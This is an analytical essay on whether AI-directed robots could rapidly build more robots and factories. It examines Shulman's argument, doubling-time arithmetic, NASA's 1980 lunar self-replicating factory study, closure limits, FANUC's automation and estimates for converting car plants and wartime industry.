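# Robots Building Robots: How Fast Could Production Double, and What Would It Change?

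## The argument that robots could build their own successors

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) gave that name to a hypothetical period in which machines directed by artificial intelligence (AI) build more machines, which build more in turn, and physical production grows many times faster than it ever has. Robots already weld car bodies and carry parcels, and many of them work in plants that make other machines, but people still plan the work, do most of the assembly and build the factories. The argument concerns what would happen if AI took over the planning and then, through robots, the physical work. Nearly all of it depends on AI that can control machines about as well as people control their own bodies, which does not exist yet.

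Carl Shulman, then an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave an influential version of this argument in June 2023 in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked what the months and years after AI matched the best human researchers would look like. Shulman replied that many people get stuck here because they can picture very clever software on servers but not how it would change anything outside them. He compared robot makers, which produced only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year and had revenue of tens of billions of dollars, with car makers, which produced more than 60 million vehicles and had revenue of over two trillion. If AI could run robots well, it would be profitable to convert the car industry to making them, much as American manufacturers switched to weapons in the Second World War. Shulman thought an industry of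 that size might make a billion robots a year. Those robots would then build factories and more robots, and their number would double in less than a year, and later in months.

Shulman talked this through rather than numbering it, but it comes apart into six premises:

1. AI can direct physical work. It can run robots, vehicles and machine tools about as well as people run their own bodies.
2. Until there are enough robots, people supply the hands and AI tells them what to do.
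3. Existing industry, above all car manufacturing, converts to making robots.
4. The robots staff new factories, which they also help to build, and those factories make more robots.
5. Whoever owns the output puts most of it back into machines and plant instead of consuming it.
6. No input that is slow to expand, such as a component, a mineral or electricity, stops the loop early.

Reinvestment is mostly unspoken in the interview. Shulman asked how fast the system could double, which presupposes that somebody wants it to.

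The process can start only if AI can control machines. AI-guided workers and converted car plants then determine how many robots exist by the time robots matter as a workforce. After that, robot-staffed factories and reinvestment set the pace of doubling, and scarce inputs can slow the doublings or end them. An error about AI control would therefore invalidate a forecast, while even a large error about car plants could leave it roughly right about the eventual outcome but too early about when it arrives.

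### What later researchers tested

Most of the later estimates assume that AI can control machines. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, is an exception. It compares robots with people task by task. In February 2026 robots were already delivering food in several cities, and Amazon's Vulcan arm was picking items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Robots were less capable at assembly. None had attempted to wire the inside of a desktop computer, and the closest any came to assembling furniture was a university robot that held planks in position while a person drove the screws. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, and their developers seldom showed that a skill learned on one object carried over to another.

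So the condition did not hold at that point. Shulman's argument depends on whether robots fell short because of their software or their bodies, since it assumes capable software. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the bodies are good enough. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through them, so a machine under competent control can do skilled work. This is good evidence for jobs where nobody can be present and slow work is acceptable, but it seems weaker for assembly at factory speed. Shulman also told Patel that hands were probably the scarcest part of a robot, partly because manufacturers make them in such small runs.

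Estimates of how quickly existing industry could be converted to making robots differ widely. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), suggested that converted car factories might reach a billion humanoid robots a year within about five years. Denain and Rivière, in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), thought 5 to 10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030 if demand took off at the end of 2027. Part of the gap arises because they set out to answer different questions. Denain and Rivière assumed ordinary human managers and workers throughout and left out robots that build robots. They also found that precision gearboxes, which robot joints need, would run short long before cameras or batteries did.

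In a technical series, Binder examines whether robots and factories could reproduce the whole industrial system. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) uses government tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate a doubling time of about a year if people consume nothing. Assuming poorer mines, slower construction and some consumption gives longer doubling times, but growth is still fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) addresses the problem that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to start growing at that rate. Binder assumes full automation, meaning that AI and machines can do every task involved in producing machines, materials, energy and factories. On this view, economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly betting that full automation will not happen, which Binder calls "a claim about technology rather than economics".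 That seems a fair description of the disagreement, but it also means that the calculation cannot settle it.

These estimates come from a fairly small circle of people. Shulman advised Davidson on earlier work about the speed of AI progress, Binder works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting one of their two methods. Their agreement on a doubling time of about a year is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had no connection to each other.

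### Why an ordinary economy runs short of workers

A company that builds a second factory needs a second workforce. In 80,000 Hours' 2024 interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman said that as factories multiply and the number of workers per factory falls, each additional factory is worth less. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that the human population grows by about 1% a year, which would double it in about 70 years. Savings can pay for machines to multiply much faster than that, but without enough workers to run them, the extra machines would stand idle.

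*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives the standard economic account. An economy can produce more capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment, but it cannot produce more labour. Producers today cannot easily substitute one for the other, so whichever is scarcer limits output. In a textbook case, capital earns a third of all income and producers can substitute between capital and labour as easily as the evidence allows. Doubling the capital while the workforce stays fixed then raises output by about 26%, and ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, raise it only tenfold. Rich countries have therefore relied for growth on inventions that make each worker more productive, which have added about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

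Computers are a real example of this. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic as people once did for a living, but the value produced hasn't grown by billions of times, because the other things that arithmetic must be combined with haven't grown as fast. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a doubling of the world's computing power has historically brought perhaps a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. Doubling a population, by contrast, roughly doubles output once the new people have buildings and tools, since they can do everything the existing people do. Japan has far more people than Singapore and a correspondingly larger economy, built by repeating much the same activities.

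A robot that could do any physical job, run by AI that could do any mental one, would belong with the people in this comparison. It would also be a manufactured good. Trammell and Korinek reduce the resulting economy to one line, in which K is the stock of machines:

growth of K per year = (s × A − d) × K

A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, s is the share of output that goes back into building machines, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. The model has no term for workers. If A, s and d stay fixed, the number of machines, K, grows by the same percentage every year, even without new inventions.

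The doubling time depends heavily on how much output is reinvested. Suppose each machine builds one machine a year and a tenth of the stock wears out annually. If all output is reinvested, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.9 a year and doubles in about nine months (0.69 divided by 0.9). If half is reinvested, doubling takes about 21 months, and if a fifth is reinvested, it takes nearly seven years. According to Binder, people now consume roughly four-fifths of what the economy produces, so the machines in this example would take nearly seven years to double if spending habits did not change. Binder expects those habits to change, because reinvestment is low today partly for lack of workers to staff new factories.

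### Robots in service, robots per year, and doublings

Discussions of robot numbers often confuse the stock, which is the number of robots in service, with output, which is the number that factories make in a year. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the 2025 stock of industrial robots at 5 million, up 9% on the year, and reports that factories installed more than 600,000 new ones. The stock rose by about 410,000, so close to 200,000 older machines must have gone out of service. At 9% a year, the stock doubles in eight years.

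Denain and Rivière estimate that 16,000 humanoid robots, which have roughly the shape of a person, were produced in 2025. This is the most often quoted figure for humanoids, but it covers one year's output, not the total stock, which is harder to estimate. Davidson and Hadshar added up production of every model they could find, deliberately counting some twice, and still got fewer than 100,000 humanoids ever made as of 2025. Over half of those were companion and social robots, which are of no use in a factory.

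The number of robots grows exponentially only if output rises along with the stock, which happens when robots go to work on new robot factories and on the mines, power stations and parts makers that supply them. Converting car plants to make robots is not enough by itself. If the converted plants made a steady 100 million robots a year, the stock would double from 100 million to 200 million in the second year, but the next doubling would take two years and the one after that four.

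When growth is exponential, the time to reach a target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. Going from 16,000 robots to one billion takes about 16 doublings, because 16 doublings multiply the starting number by 65,536. Going from 10 million to one billion takes fewer than seven. The calculation works for either the number of robots in existence or the rate of production, as long as the starting figure and the target use the same measure.

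| Starting number | Doublings to one billion | Years, doubling every 6 months | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 15.9 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 31.9 |
| 10 million | 6.6 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 100 million | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Ten million robots that double every year reach a billion sooner than 16,000 that double every six months. The starting stock therefore matters as much as the doubling time, which gets most of the attention. This is why Shulman spent so much of the argument on car factories and human workers. Without them, the first nine or ten doublings, from thousands to millions, would have to come from a very small industry. Denain and Rivière found humanoid output doubling every six months, but called the trend anomalous because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

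### People as the first hands

Human hands are the only dexterous equipment that already exists in the billions. Shulman told Patel that factory workers spend much of the day looking at things and deciding what to do, and guessed that hand motions make up about a tenth of the work. If AI did the looking and deciding, the same workers could do far more manual work, and office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could join them. With the camera, microphone and speaker in a smartphone and headset, AI could watch a novice and talk them through a job that used to require years of training.

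In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, AI guides human workers. Fully autonomous robot factories come next, followed much later by machines that build things on an atomic scale. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill kept the same sequence in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026). In the first stage, workers wear sensors, and AI uses the recordings to advise each worker on the spot and to find better ways to run the whole plant. On a large building project, it could follow everybody at once and change the plan as the work went along. None of this needs new hardware, so Davidson and Hadshar expect it to come before robot factories, at a speed that depends on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

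They estimate that physical output would rise roughly tenfold, from three factors. First, better individual workers would double output. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that a worker three standard deviations above the mean, better than all but about one in 740, produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average, and American labourers' pay ranges from $13 to $26 an hour. Second, better-run firms would triple output, since firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. They stopped at two standard deviations for firms because AI without robots cannot quickly replace a plant's old equipment. Third, people moving from office work to manual work would double output again. They give no data for this, saying only that it "could easily be another 2X".

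Two times three times two is twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to "~10X". The product is about five using the low end of each measured range and about fourteen using the high end. They describe the piece as a rough research note.

The more serious problem is that the numbers measure spreads in pay and productivity among existing workers and firms. They don't come from a trial in which AI coached average workers and someone measured their output. The best worker in a plant may be stronger, more practised or using a better machine, and coaching through an earpiece provides none of these advantages. The factors may also overlap. A firm can be productive partly because it employs good workers, and multiplying the two factors then counts the same advantage twice. Shulman's own figure of five to ten times has a similar weakness. It rests on the gap between average world income, around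 $10,000 a year, and the pay of skilled workers in rich countries, who also have better roads, power supplies and equipment.

Workers also need machines to be productive, so doubling the number of people on a factory floor will not double output if the equipment stays the same. In the textbook case above, doubling labour alone raises output by about 59%. Shulman conceded this, calling the five-to-tenfold figure a naive view that ignores the delay in building tools for the extra workers. Running night shifts on existing machines would avoid some of this delay. Davidson and Hadshar are also more cautious when they estimate the speed of robot doublings. They allow AI management a factor of two to four, instead of the six that better workers and better firms would imply, because new factories are hard to build quickly. Binder treats the gap between average and leading plants separately, as one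 of several adjustments in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026).

Whatever its size, the gain happens once. Coaching can make people only so efficient and doesn't increase their number, so this stage raises production without starting a feedback loop. It does enlarge the stock of robots from which the loop begins. If a tenfold gain carried over in full to robot production, it would equal 3.3 doublings, and a fivefold gain would equal 2.3. At one doubling a year, halving the estimated gain would delay the process by about a year.

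## What a self-replicating system of machines must contain

The robots in Shulman's argument would have to copy much more than themselves. A robot contains motors, gears, bearings, chips and wire. Other machines make those parts out of materials from smelters and chemical works, and all of these plants need electricity. If the number of robots doubles but the number of motor factories does not, robot production soon stops rising.

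"Self-replicating robots" can mean a single robot that builds a copy of itself, a factory where robots assemble robots from parts the factory buys, or a whole industrial system, from mines to chip plants, that makes everything needed to build a second one. Only the industrial system can keep growing without an outside supplier. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that individual robots will ever copy themselves. They expect a large array of machines, spread over many factories, that can reproduce only as a whole.

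*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, gives an extreme example of how little copying can involve. In this hypothetical case, each industrial robot in a row is complete except for one fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts working. The first robot has in a sense reproduced, but whoever built the row did almost all of the work. At the other extreme would be a machine that could copy itself out of a cloud of mixed atoms. Judging any claim of self-replication therefore requires knowing what the machine starts with.

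### From free parts to raw soil

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study self-copying machines seriously, in the late 1940s. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, his design used one set of instructions in two ways. The machine first follows the instructions to build a new body, then copies them into that body without interpreting them and switches it on. Living cells use DNA in much the same way. This design avoids a common objection, that a self-copying machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on for ever.

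Von Neumann described this machine only informally. It floats in a "sea" of spare parts, picks them up one at a time, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones together. His mathematical proof is about a more abstract version, a pattern on an endless chequerboard. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann designed a pattern that could build any passive pattern on the board, including a copy of itself. This shows that self-copying is logically possible. We can learn little about factories from it, because a factory has to get its parts from somewhere.

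Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, credit another mathematician, Edward Moore, with the first practical proposal. In 1956 Moore suggested a machine that would copy itself from natural materials instead of parts from a stockroom. The NASA team later planned to get there in four phases:

- **Phase A:** a robot arm assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy then does the same.
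- **Phase B:** the arm also assembles other useful products.
- **Phase C:** the system receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so it must make all the parts, including those of its part-making machines.
- **Phase D:** the system receives only ores and soil.

The team expected Phase C to be much harder than the first two, and Phase D to be the hardest. They estimated that the program for a factory that starts from lunar soil would be up to a trillion bits long, about a million times the estimate for von Neumann's chequerboard machine.

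### NASA's lunar factory

The study ran for ten weeks in 1980. Its best-known design starts with a 100-tonne "seed" that lands on the Moon and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots bring in soil, a chemical plant separates it into elements, and other machines cast, cut and assemble parts under a roof of solar cells. The factory grows outwards by making more of the same equipment.

Assembly robots make up only a small part of the seed system. Freitas and Gilbreath list them at 83 to 1,150 kilograms, or roughly 1% of its mass at most. The chemical plant weighs 15 to 76 tonnes and uses most of the power, and the solar roof weighs another 22 tonnes.

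The one-year replication time often cited for this factory was a trial value the team assumed. They then estimated that making 100 tonnes of such equipment a year would take 63 to 146 tonnes of machinery. Because that range includes the 100-tonne seed, they considered the design tentatively feasible. On the same estimates, replication could take about 0.6 to 1.5 years. The total of 63 to 146 tonnes matches the listed items only if the three tonnes of equipment for making electronics are left out.

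The one-year replication time was also a working year, which the team counts as two calendar years in its growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the lunar night. The design therefore doubles about every two calendar years. Freitas and Merkle list the replication time simply as one year, although Robert Freitas worked on both publications.

The study's forecast that output would reach about a million tonnes a year after ten years also needs care. It assumes that all existing units work together on each new one, which starts contributing as soon as it is finished. In the growth formula above, this is a continuous growth rate of 1, so output doubles every 0.69 working years. If output doubled once per working year, it would be 51,200 tonnes after ten working years. The faster doubling multiplies output 24-fold over that period.

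### How missing parts limit growth

Closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that a machine system can produce itself. The NASA team also asked whether the system could control its own work, which they called information closure. In Shulman's argument, AI would provide that control. For full closure, the system must make every kind of part, in large enough numbers and quickly enough. A factory that can make only half the ball bearings its copy needs still depends on a supplier.

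Earlier studies of manufacturing in space concluded that a factory could make 90 to 96% of what it needed by mass. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts" because the factory would need small amounts of them but could not make them. Freitas and Merkle note that if a lunar factory could make 96% of what it needed, the project would have to launch only a twenty-fifth as much material. But these studies looked at factories that made other products rather than copies of themselves, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

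Even a small import can end exponential growth if its supply is fixed. Suppose that 5% of each copy's mass must come from outside and that suppliers can deliver at most 1,000 tonnes a year. A 100-tonne system that doubles every year needs 5 tonnes of imports in its first year and 640 tonnes in its eighth, when it grows from 12,800 to 25,600 tonnes. In the ninth year it would need 1,280 tonnes, more than suppliers can deliver, so its output stops rising at 20,000 tonnes a year (1,000 divided by 0.05).

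From then on, the system grows linearly, adding 20,000 tonnes every year. The next three doublings take 1.3 years, 2.6 years and more than five years. If a tenth of the machines also wear out each year, growth stops at 200,000 tonnes, because replacing them then takes all the output.

| Closure by mass | Highest possible output with 1,000 tonnes of imports a year | Years of annual doubling to get there from 100 tonnes a year |
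|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 tonnes a year | 6.6 |
| 95% | 20,000 tonnes a year | 7.6 |
| 99% | 100,000 tonnes a year | 10.0 |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 tonnes a year | 13.3 |

Cutting the imported share from 5% to 0.1% raises the ceiling fiftyfold, but at one doubling a year, the system reaches it less than six years later. In the long run, the growth of imports matters more than their initial size. If suppliers expand by 10% a year and the imported share stays the same, the machine system's growth will eventually slow to 10% a year, however quickly it can make everything else.

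The last few per cent of closure can require far more raw material than the rest. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery. If the machinery contained the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, getting all of them would take 2,984 kilograms of soil. Their own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. In both cases, 2 to 14 kilograms was enough for more than 90% closure. The calculation assumes that the factory recovers 93% of every element, which seems generous for the rare ones. Still, it shows that engineers can improve closure by changing the machines as well as by adding new processes. For example, the lunar design used aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt.

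Full closure must be possible for a large enough system, because the world's industry has no outside supplier. Freitas and Merkle make this argument about American factories, which collectively make more factories. People run those factories, so the example shows that industry can produce the materials and energy it needs, but not that machines can do so without people.

Their other example, Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, is weaker. Ford brought in ore, coal and rubber from its own mines and plantations and made steel, glass, tyres and engines there. The complex came close to making every part of a car, but to replicate itself it would also have had to make blast furnaces, presses and machine tools.

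### Lackner and Wendt's desert machines

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a self-copying system for deserts on Earth. Its small robots, which they called auxons, would run on electrified ceramic tracks. Some would scrape up topsoil and carry it to ovens, which would extract metals and silicon. Others would turn these materials into more robots and solar panels. When the solar array was big enough, the colony would stop growing and supply electricity or remove carbon dioxide from the air.

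Freitas and Merkle give a doubling time of three to six months for the auxons. Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself*, a magazine article based on interviews with both physicists, gives six months and adds that a colony the size of a football field could cover the continent in ten years. But at that rate, the colony would double 20 times in ten years and cover about 5,600 square kilometres, roughly the size of Delaware. Covering North America would take about 32 doublings, or 16 years.

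The sources also disagree about whether the system had closure, meaning that it could copy itself without material from outside. Bass writes that it did. Freitas and Merkle accept this only in part, and they seem to be right. Lackner and Wendt described a way to separate the ten most common elements in desert soil, using process chemicals made from the same ten elements. But they did not list the elements in the robots, furnaces, sensors and chip-making plant, so nobody could check whether ten were enough. The process would also run at up to 2,300°C, and they acknowledged that hydrogen might leak at such temperatures.

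Lackner and Wendt avoided rare elements because, to extract them, the colony would have to dig up and heat far more soil than it turned into machines. This would use more energy and slow the colony's growth.

### Robots that make robots today

FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer of robots and machine tools, is the usual real-world example. A writer for the trade magazine Design World described its robots as machines that "replicate themselves 24 hours a day, seven days a week". According to Freitas and Merkle, FANUC opened a $38 million robot-making plant in January 1981 and ran it without people for one or two shifts out of three, but the plant failed commercially and eventually closed. In 1998 the company tried again with a two-armed robot that used a camera and force sensors to assemble smaller robots. Freitas and Merkle call the robots in this factory effectively self-replicating "given parts",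 which puts the factory at about Phase A of the NASA plan.

FANUC has since made real progress towards Phase C by automating more of its parts production. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant, opened in 2018, where machines do everything from unloading raw workpieces to inspecting finished robot components. A conveyor then takes the components to the robot factory next door. FANUC also makes its own motors and controllers, and robots at its amplifier factories do every step from mounting the circuit boards to testing.

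But metal, chips and electricity still come from outside, and people still do some of the assembly, for instance on machine-tool spindles. FANUC also sells most of its robots. According to *FANUC produces 750000th robot*, a notice from the International Federation of Robotics, the company was making about 8,000 robots a month when it reached that total, and its largest group of customers was car makers and their suppliers. If FANUC had kept all its robots, it would have had many more robot arms but no more steel or chips.

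An automated factory does not build the next one either. Freitas and Merkle point out that engineers usually have to develop and debug each robotic assembly process for a particular product. Even routine production needs people. A commenter on the forum post *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* described a former employer that had spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining completely. Its machines commonly ran for six hours or more without human help, but the company still needed people. This is one person's recollection, though it fits the FANUC history. AI of the kind Shulman assumes could take over the engineering and troubleshooting, but the factory would still need materials and parts.

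RepRap, an open-source 3D printer designed to make parts for more printers, can print its own plastic parts but not its motors or control electronics. People must supply those components and the plastic, then assemble the printer. FANUC's robots have roughly the opposite gaps, since they assemble machines, but from parts that in many cases they did not make.

A plant where humanoids helped to build humanoids would be much like FANUC's. The robots would replace some of the people on the assembly line, but chips, bearings, magnets and battery materials would still come from suppliers. If precision gearboxes are the part that runs short, as Denain and Rivière expect, adding robots to the humanoid line would not help much, though using them to work in gearbox factories or build new ones might.

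### Why chips and precision parts come last

Chips are light, so importing them costs little, but making them takes a great deal of equipment. Freitas and Merkle cite many tons of machinery producing a few ounces of chips, and put the ratio of machinery to chips at roughly 35,000 to one by weight. To avoid importing chips, each copy of the lunar factory would need its own three tonnes of electronics equipment, which is far more than the chips themselves weigh.

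Closure gets easier as a system grows, partly because some equipment does not work below a certain scale. Even the lunar factory's chemical plant was close to its minimum size. A small system must also copy a whole chip plant to make a handful of chips, while in a large economy the same plant can supply millions of robots. Freitas and Gilbreath said that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

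Chip-making equipment also contains special parts, which need further machines to make them. The NASA team described this as a series. If making each part on the list requires, on average, half a new part, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 and stops. If each requires 0.9 of a new part, the list grows to 10,000, and if each requires one or more, the list never stops growing. The number is probably low for ordinary brackets and shafts, since the same few machine tools can make thousands of different shapes. It is probably much higher for chips, which need very pure materials and equipment that has few other uses.

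Precision bearings and gearboxes pose a milder version of the problem. The machines that grind them need accurate bearings themselves, so a system must be able to make precise parts before it can make more of these machines.

For these reasons, closure by mass can be a misleading measure. In 1995 the computer scientist Raj Reddy listed "95% self-replicating systems" among the goals that would be within technological reach in twenty years, as Freitas and Merkle recount. A system could produce 95% of its own mass without making any chips, and its robots would not work without imported ones. This would matter less at first on Earth than on the Moon, since a new machine industry could buy chips from existing plants. Once its orders exceeded what those plants could supply, it would have to build more chip plants as well.

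## Converting car factories to make robots

Shulman told Patel that the car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year if it produced the same mass of robots as it now does of cars. He gave the number of cars made each year, over 60 million, but no weights. His figure is consistent with an average car weighing about 1.5 tonnes and a robot about 90 kilograms. At those weights, 60 million cars weigh 90 million tonnes, the same as a billion robots, so nearly 17 robots would replace each car.

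Todd made a similar calculation in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, using 90 million cars a year (the higher count probably includes vans and trucks) and 80-kilogram robots. Those cars have as much mass as 1.7 billion such robots. Todd assumed a "conversion efficiency" of 50%, which leaves about 840 million, and rounded this to a billion. He gave no source for the 50% and asked readers who knew about manufacturing how feasible the conversion was.

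Todd also estimated what the robots would cost, since car makers would convert only if buyers wanted them. He started with a humanoid that costs $100,000, with about 10,000 built each year. He then assumed that the unit cost would fall by 20% each time cumulative production doubled, a pattern called an experience curve. Across industries, the observed fall ranges from 5 to 40%. After ten doublings, a humanoid would cost about $10,000. Because a humanoid needs only about a tenth of a car's materials, he thought it might eventually cost $1,000, which he doubled to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make.

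A $10,000 robot that works day and night for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles that, and electricity adds three cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expected better algorithms to make this negligible within six years. The total would then be under $1 an hour, far below wages in rich countries. Todd thought demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year.

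These prices also help check the comparison by weight. On Shulman's numbers, the car industry earns about $2 trillion from 90 million tonnes of cars, or $22 a kilogram. At that price, a 90-kilogram robot would cost $2,000, which is Todd's most hopeful figure. At $10,000 each, $2 trillion would buy only 200 million robots. Shulman said that cars are worth "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots, and expected savings on wages to help make up the difference. But a $100,000 humanoid costs about fifty times as much per kilogram as a car, so those savings would have to be very large.

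### How many robots fit in a car plant

Denain and Rivière looked at floor space instead. The American company Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 humanoid robots a year at RoboFab, its 70,000-square-foot factory. Denain and Rivière assumed that it would make 60% of that number, or 6,000 robots, which is about 0.09 per square foot a year. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year. On these figures, a converted car plant would make nine robots for every ten cars it used to make, rather than 170.

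At this density, Denain and Rivière calculated that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space. At the same density, the world's car plants, which now make 60 to 90 million cars a year, could make 54 to 81 million robots instead. Making a billion robots a year would take about 11 billion square feet, or 12 to 19 times the floor space of all those plants.

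| Basis of the estimate | Main assumptions | Robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, from Shulman's car figure | 60 million cars of 1.5 tonnes, robots of 90 kg | 1 billion |
| Mass, from Todd | 90 million cars of 1.5 tonnes, robots of 80 kg, 50% efficiency | 840 million |
| Revenue | $2 trillion a year, robots at $10,000 | 200 million |
| Floor space, from Denain and Rivière's densities | 60 to 90 million cars, 0.9 robots per car | 54 to 81 million |

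A car plant produces about 150 kilograms of product per square foot each year. At Denain and Rivière's density, a robot plant would produce seven or eight kilograms per square foot, so Todd's conversion efficiency would be about 5%, not 50%.

I would put more weight on floor space than on mass, since it at least compares one kind of assembly plant with another.

But the robot figure is based on a single factory's production target, reduced to be cautious. RoboFab was making 150 to 500 robots a year, so even the estimate of 54 million assumes that converted plants would make at least 12 times as many robots per unit of floor space as RoboFab did. Robot makers have had few customers so far, though, and little reason to pack a factory tightly. The comparison also leaves out the plants that make parts, including the precision gearboxes that are likely to run short first.

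Producing 54 to 81 million robots a year is about four doublings short of producing a billion. If production doubled every year, starting from this lower estimate would therefore delay reaching a billion robots a year by about four years. Even 54 million would be more than 3,000 times the 16,000 humanoids that manufacturers made in 2025.

### What would raise output per square foot

A factory's output depends on how many robots it can work on at once and how long each one takes. If it works on 1,000 robots at a time and each takes ten hours, it finishes 100 an hour. A robot is much smaller than a car, so a plant that makes only as many robots per square foot as a car plant makes cars must be taking longer over each one or leaving a lot of space around it. Both are plausible, the second because every workstation needs room for tools, parts and people or machines.

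Assembly time depends more on the number of parts than on their weight. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has 10,000 unique parts, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 precision gearboxes in a typical humanoid. If 17 robots replaced one car, the plant would have to install 340 to 680 of these gearboxes in the time it used to spend building the car. Designers could reduce the number by using wheels instead of legs, or simple grippers instead of hands with many joints. Denain and Rivière think robots could do much warehouse work and light manufacturing without full hands.

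Plant layout would have to change too. Car plants use a lot of space for pressing, welding and painting large steel bodies, which a robot maker could use for assembly lines or for building motors. Automation could speed up the work and let machines be placed closer together, but engineers can't automate a step efficiently while the design keeps changing.

Several moderate improvements could together close the gap. If a manufacturer halved the floor space per robot, cut assembly time to a quarter and ran the plant all 168 hours of the week instead of 80, output per square foot would rise about 17-fold. AI of the kind Shulman assumes might manage all of this, but the gains would come from new factory design, and the old car plant would contribute little beyond the building.

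### How quickly manufacturers could convert

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked Todd to look more closely at the five-year estimate for converting car plants. Kokotajlo guessed that without advanced AI, but with the urgency of a world war, output would grow about tenfold a year, from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years. He guessed it would take about a year if superintelligent AI directed the work and governments waived regulations.

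Todd broadly agreed about the case without advanced AI, but noted that wartime industry had not quite managed tenfold annual growth for five years. He found a further fivefold speed-up from superintelligence plausible. Kokotajlo himself recalled that wartime production of combat aircraft rose tenfold in a year or two and then roughly doubled each year, which also suggests a slower conversion. At that pace, robot output would take about 15 years to grow from 10,000 to a billion.

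Denain and Rivière compiled growth rates before and after the start of several wartime programmes. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, and the last column assumes the faster growth could continue for as long as necessary.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after | Years from 10,000 to a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months | 11 |
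| US tanks | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months | 8 |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months | 18 |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1 time | 4.65 times | 5 months | 7 |

None of these programmes came close to tenfold growth a year. Synthetic rubber grew fastest, from almost nothing, but building that industry still took four years and massive government funding. American and European production of artillery shells was roughly flat before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and grew by 70% a year afterwards. People managed all of these programmes, so AI might do better, but we can't tell from them how much better.

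Todd also considered what would happen if manufacturers could not use car plants. If output doubled every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years, it would grow from 10,000 to a billion in about 17 years. At around 30% a year, a rate that large companies have sustained and that Todd treated as a lower bound, it would take 44 years. He guessed that superintelligent AI could make the process two to ten times faster, which would shorten the 17-year path to roughly two to eight years.

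### What American car makers reused in 1942

In January 1942 the US government ordered car makers to stop building civilian vehicles from 1 February, as Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II* recounts. Time reported that after six months of war the industry had agreed to build 75% of the country's aircraft engines and 40% of its tanks. Its war orders came to $14 billion, equal to the value of three years of peacetime car and truck production. These figures explain why the conversion is a popular precedent, but they don't show how much of the old equipment was useful for war production.

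*CONVERSION for WAR* (Geschelin, 1942), an engineering paper, describes car plants that were converting with virtually no new machine tools. It also explains that they could not exchange a tonne of cars for a tonne of aircraft, because even where the old machines could do the job, each part took much more work. A connecting rod for the Allison aircraft engine took 93 operations, compared with 25 for one in a Cadillac. The Allison crankshaft took 80 operations instead of 62, and its cylinder block had 17 pieces instead of one. Geschelin thought the car industry's main contribution was its knowledge of how to run production.

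Other plants kept little more than the building. One Hudson Motor Car Company plant was making aircraft parts 29 days after the car equipment was moved out, according to the label on a press photograph at the Detroit Public Library. Hudson brought in whole sets of other machines to do this. It also had a head start because it had worked on arms contracts well before car production ended.

Manufacturers built new factories for complete bombers and many of the engines. During construction, Time's *Big Threes Two Thirds* reported a planned cost of $47 million for Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, 17 miles from River Rouge. When Ford gave up the plant, Time described it as a $100 million factory with just over 5 million square feet of floor space that had built more than 8,000 bombers. Thorpe's list of car-industry conversions in *The American Warfare State* marks several plants as new construction,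 including Buick's and Dodge's in Chicago. Nationally, floor space for making aircraft engines grew from 1.7 million to 75 million square feet by the end of the war.

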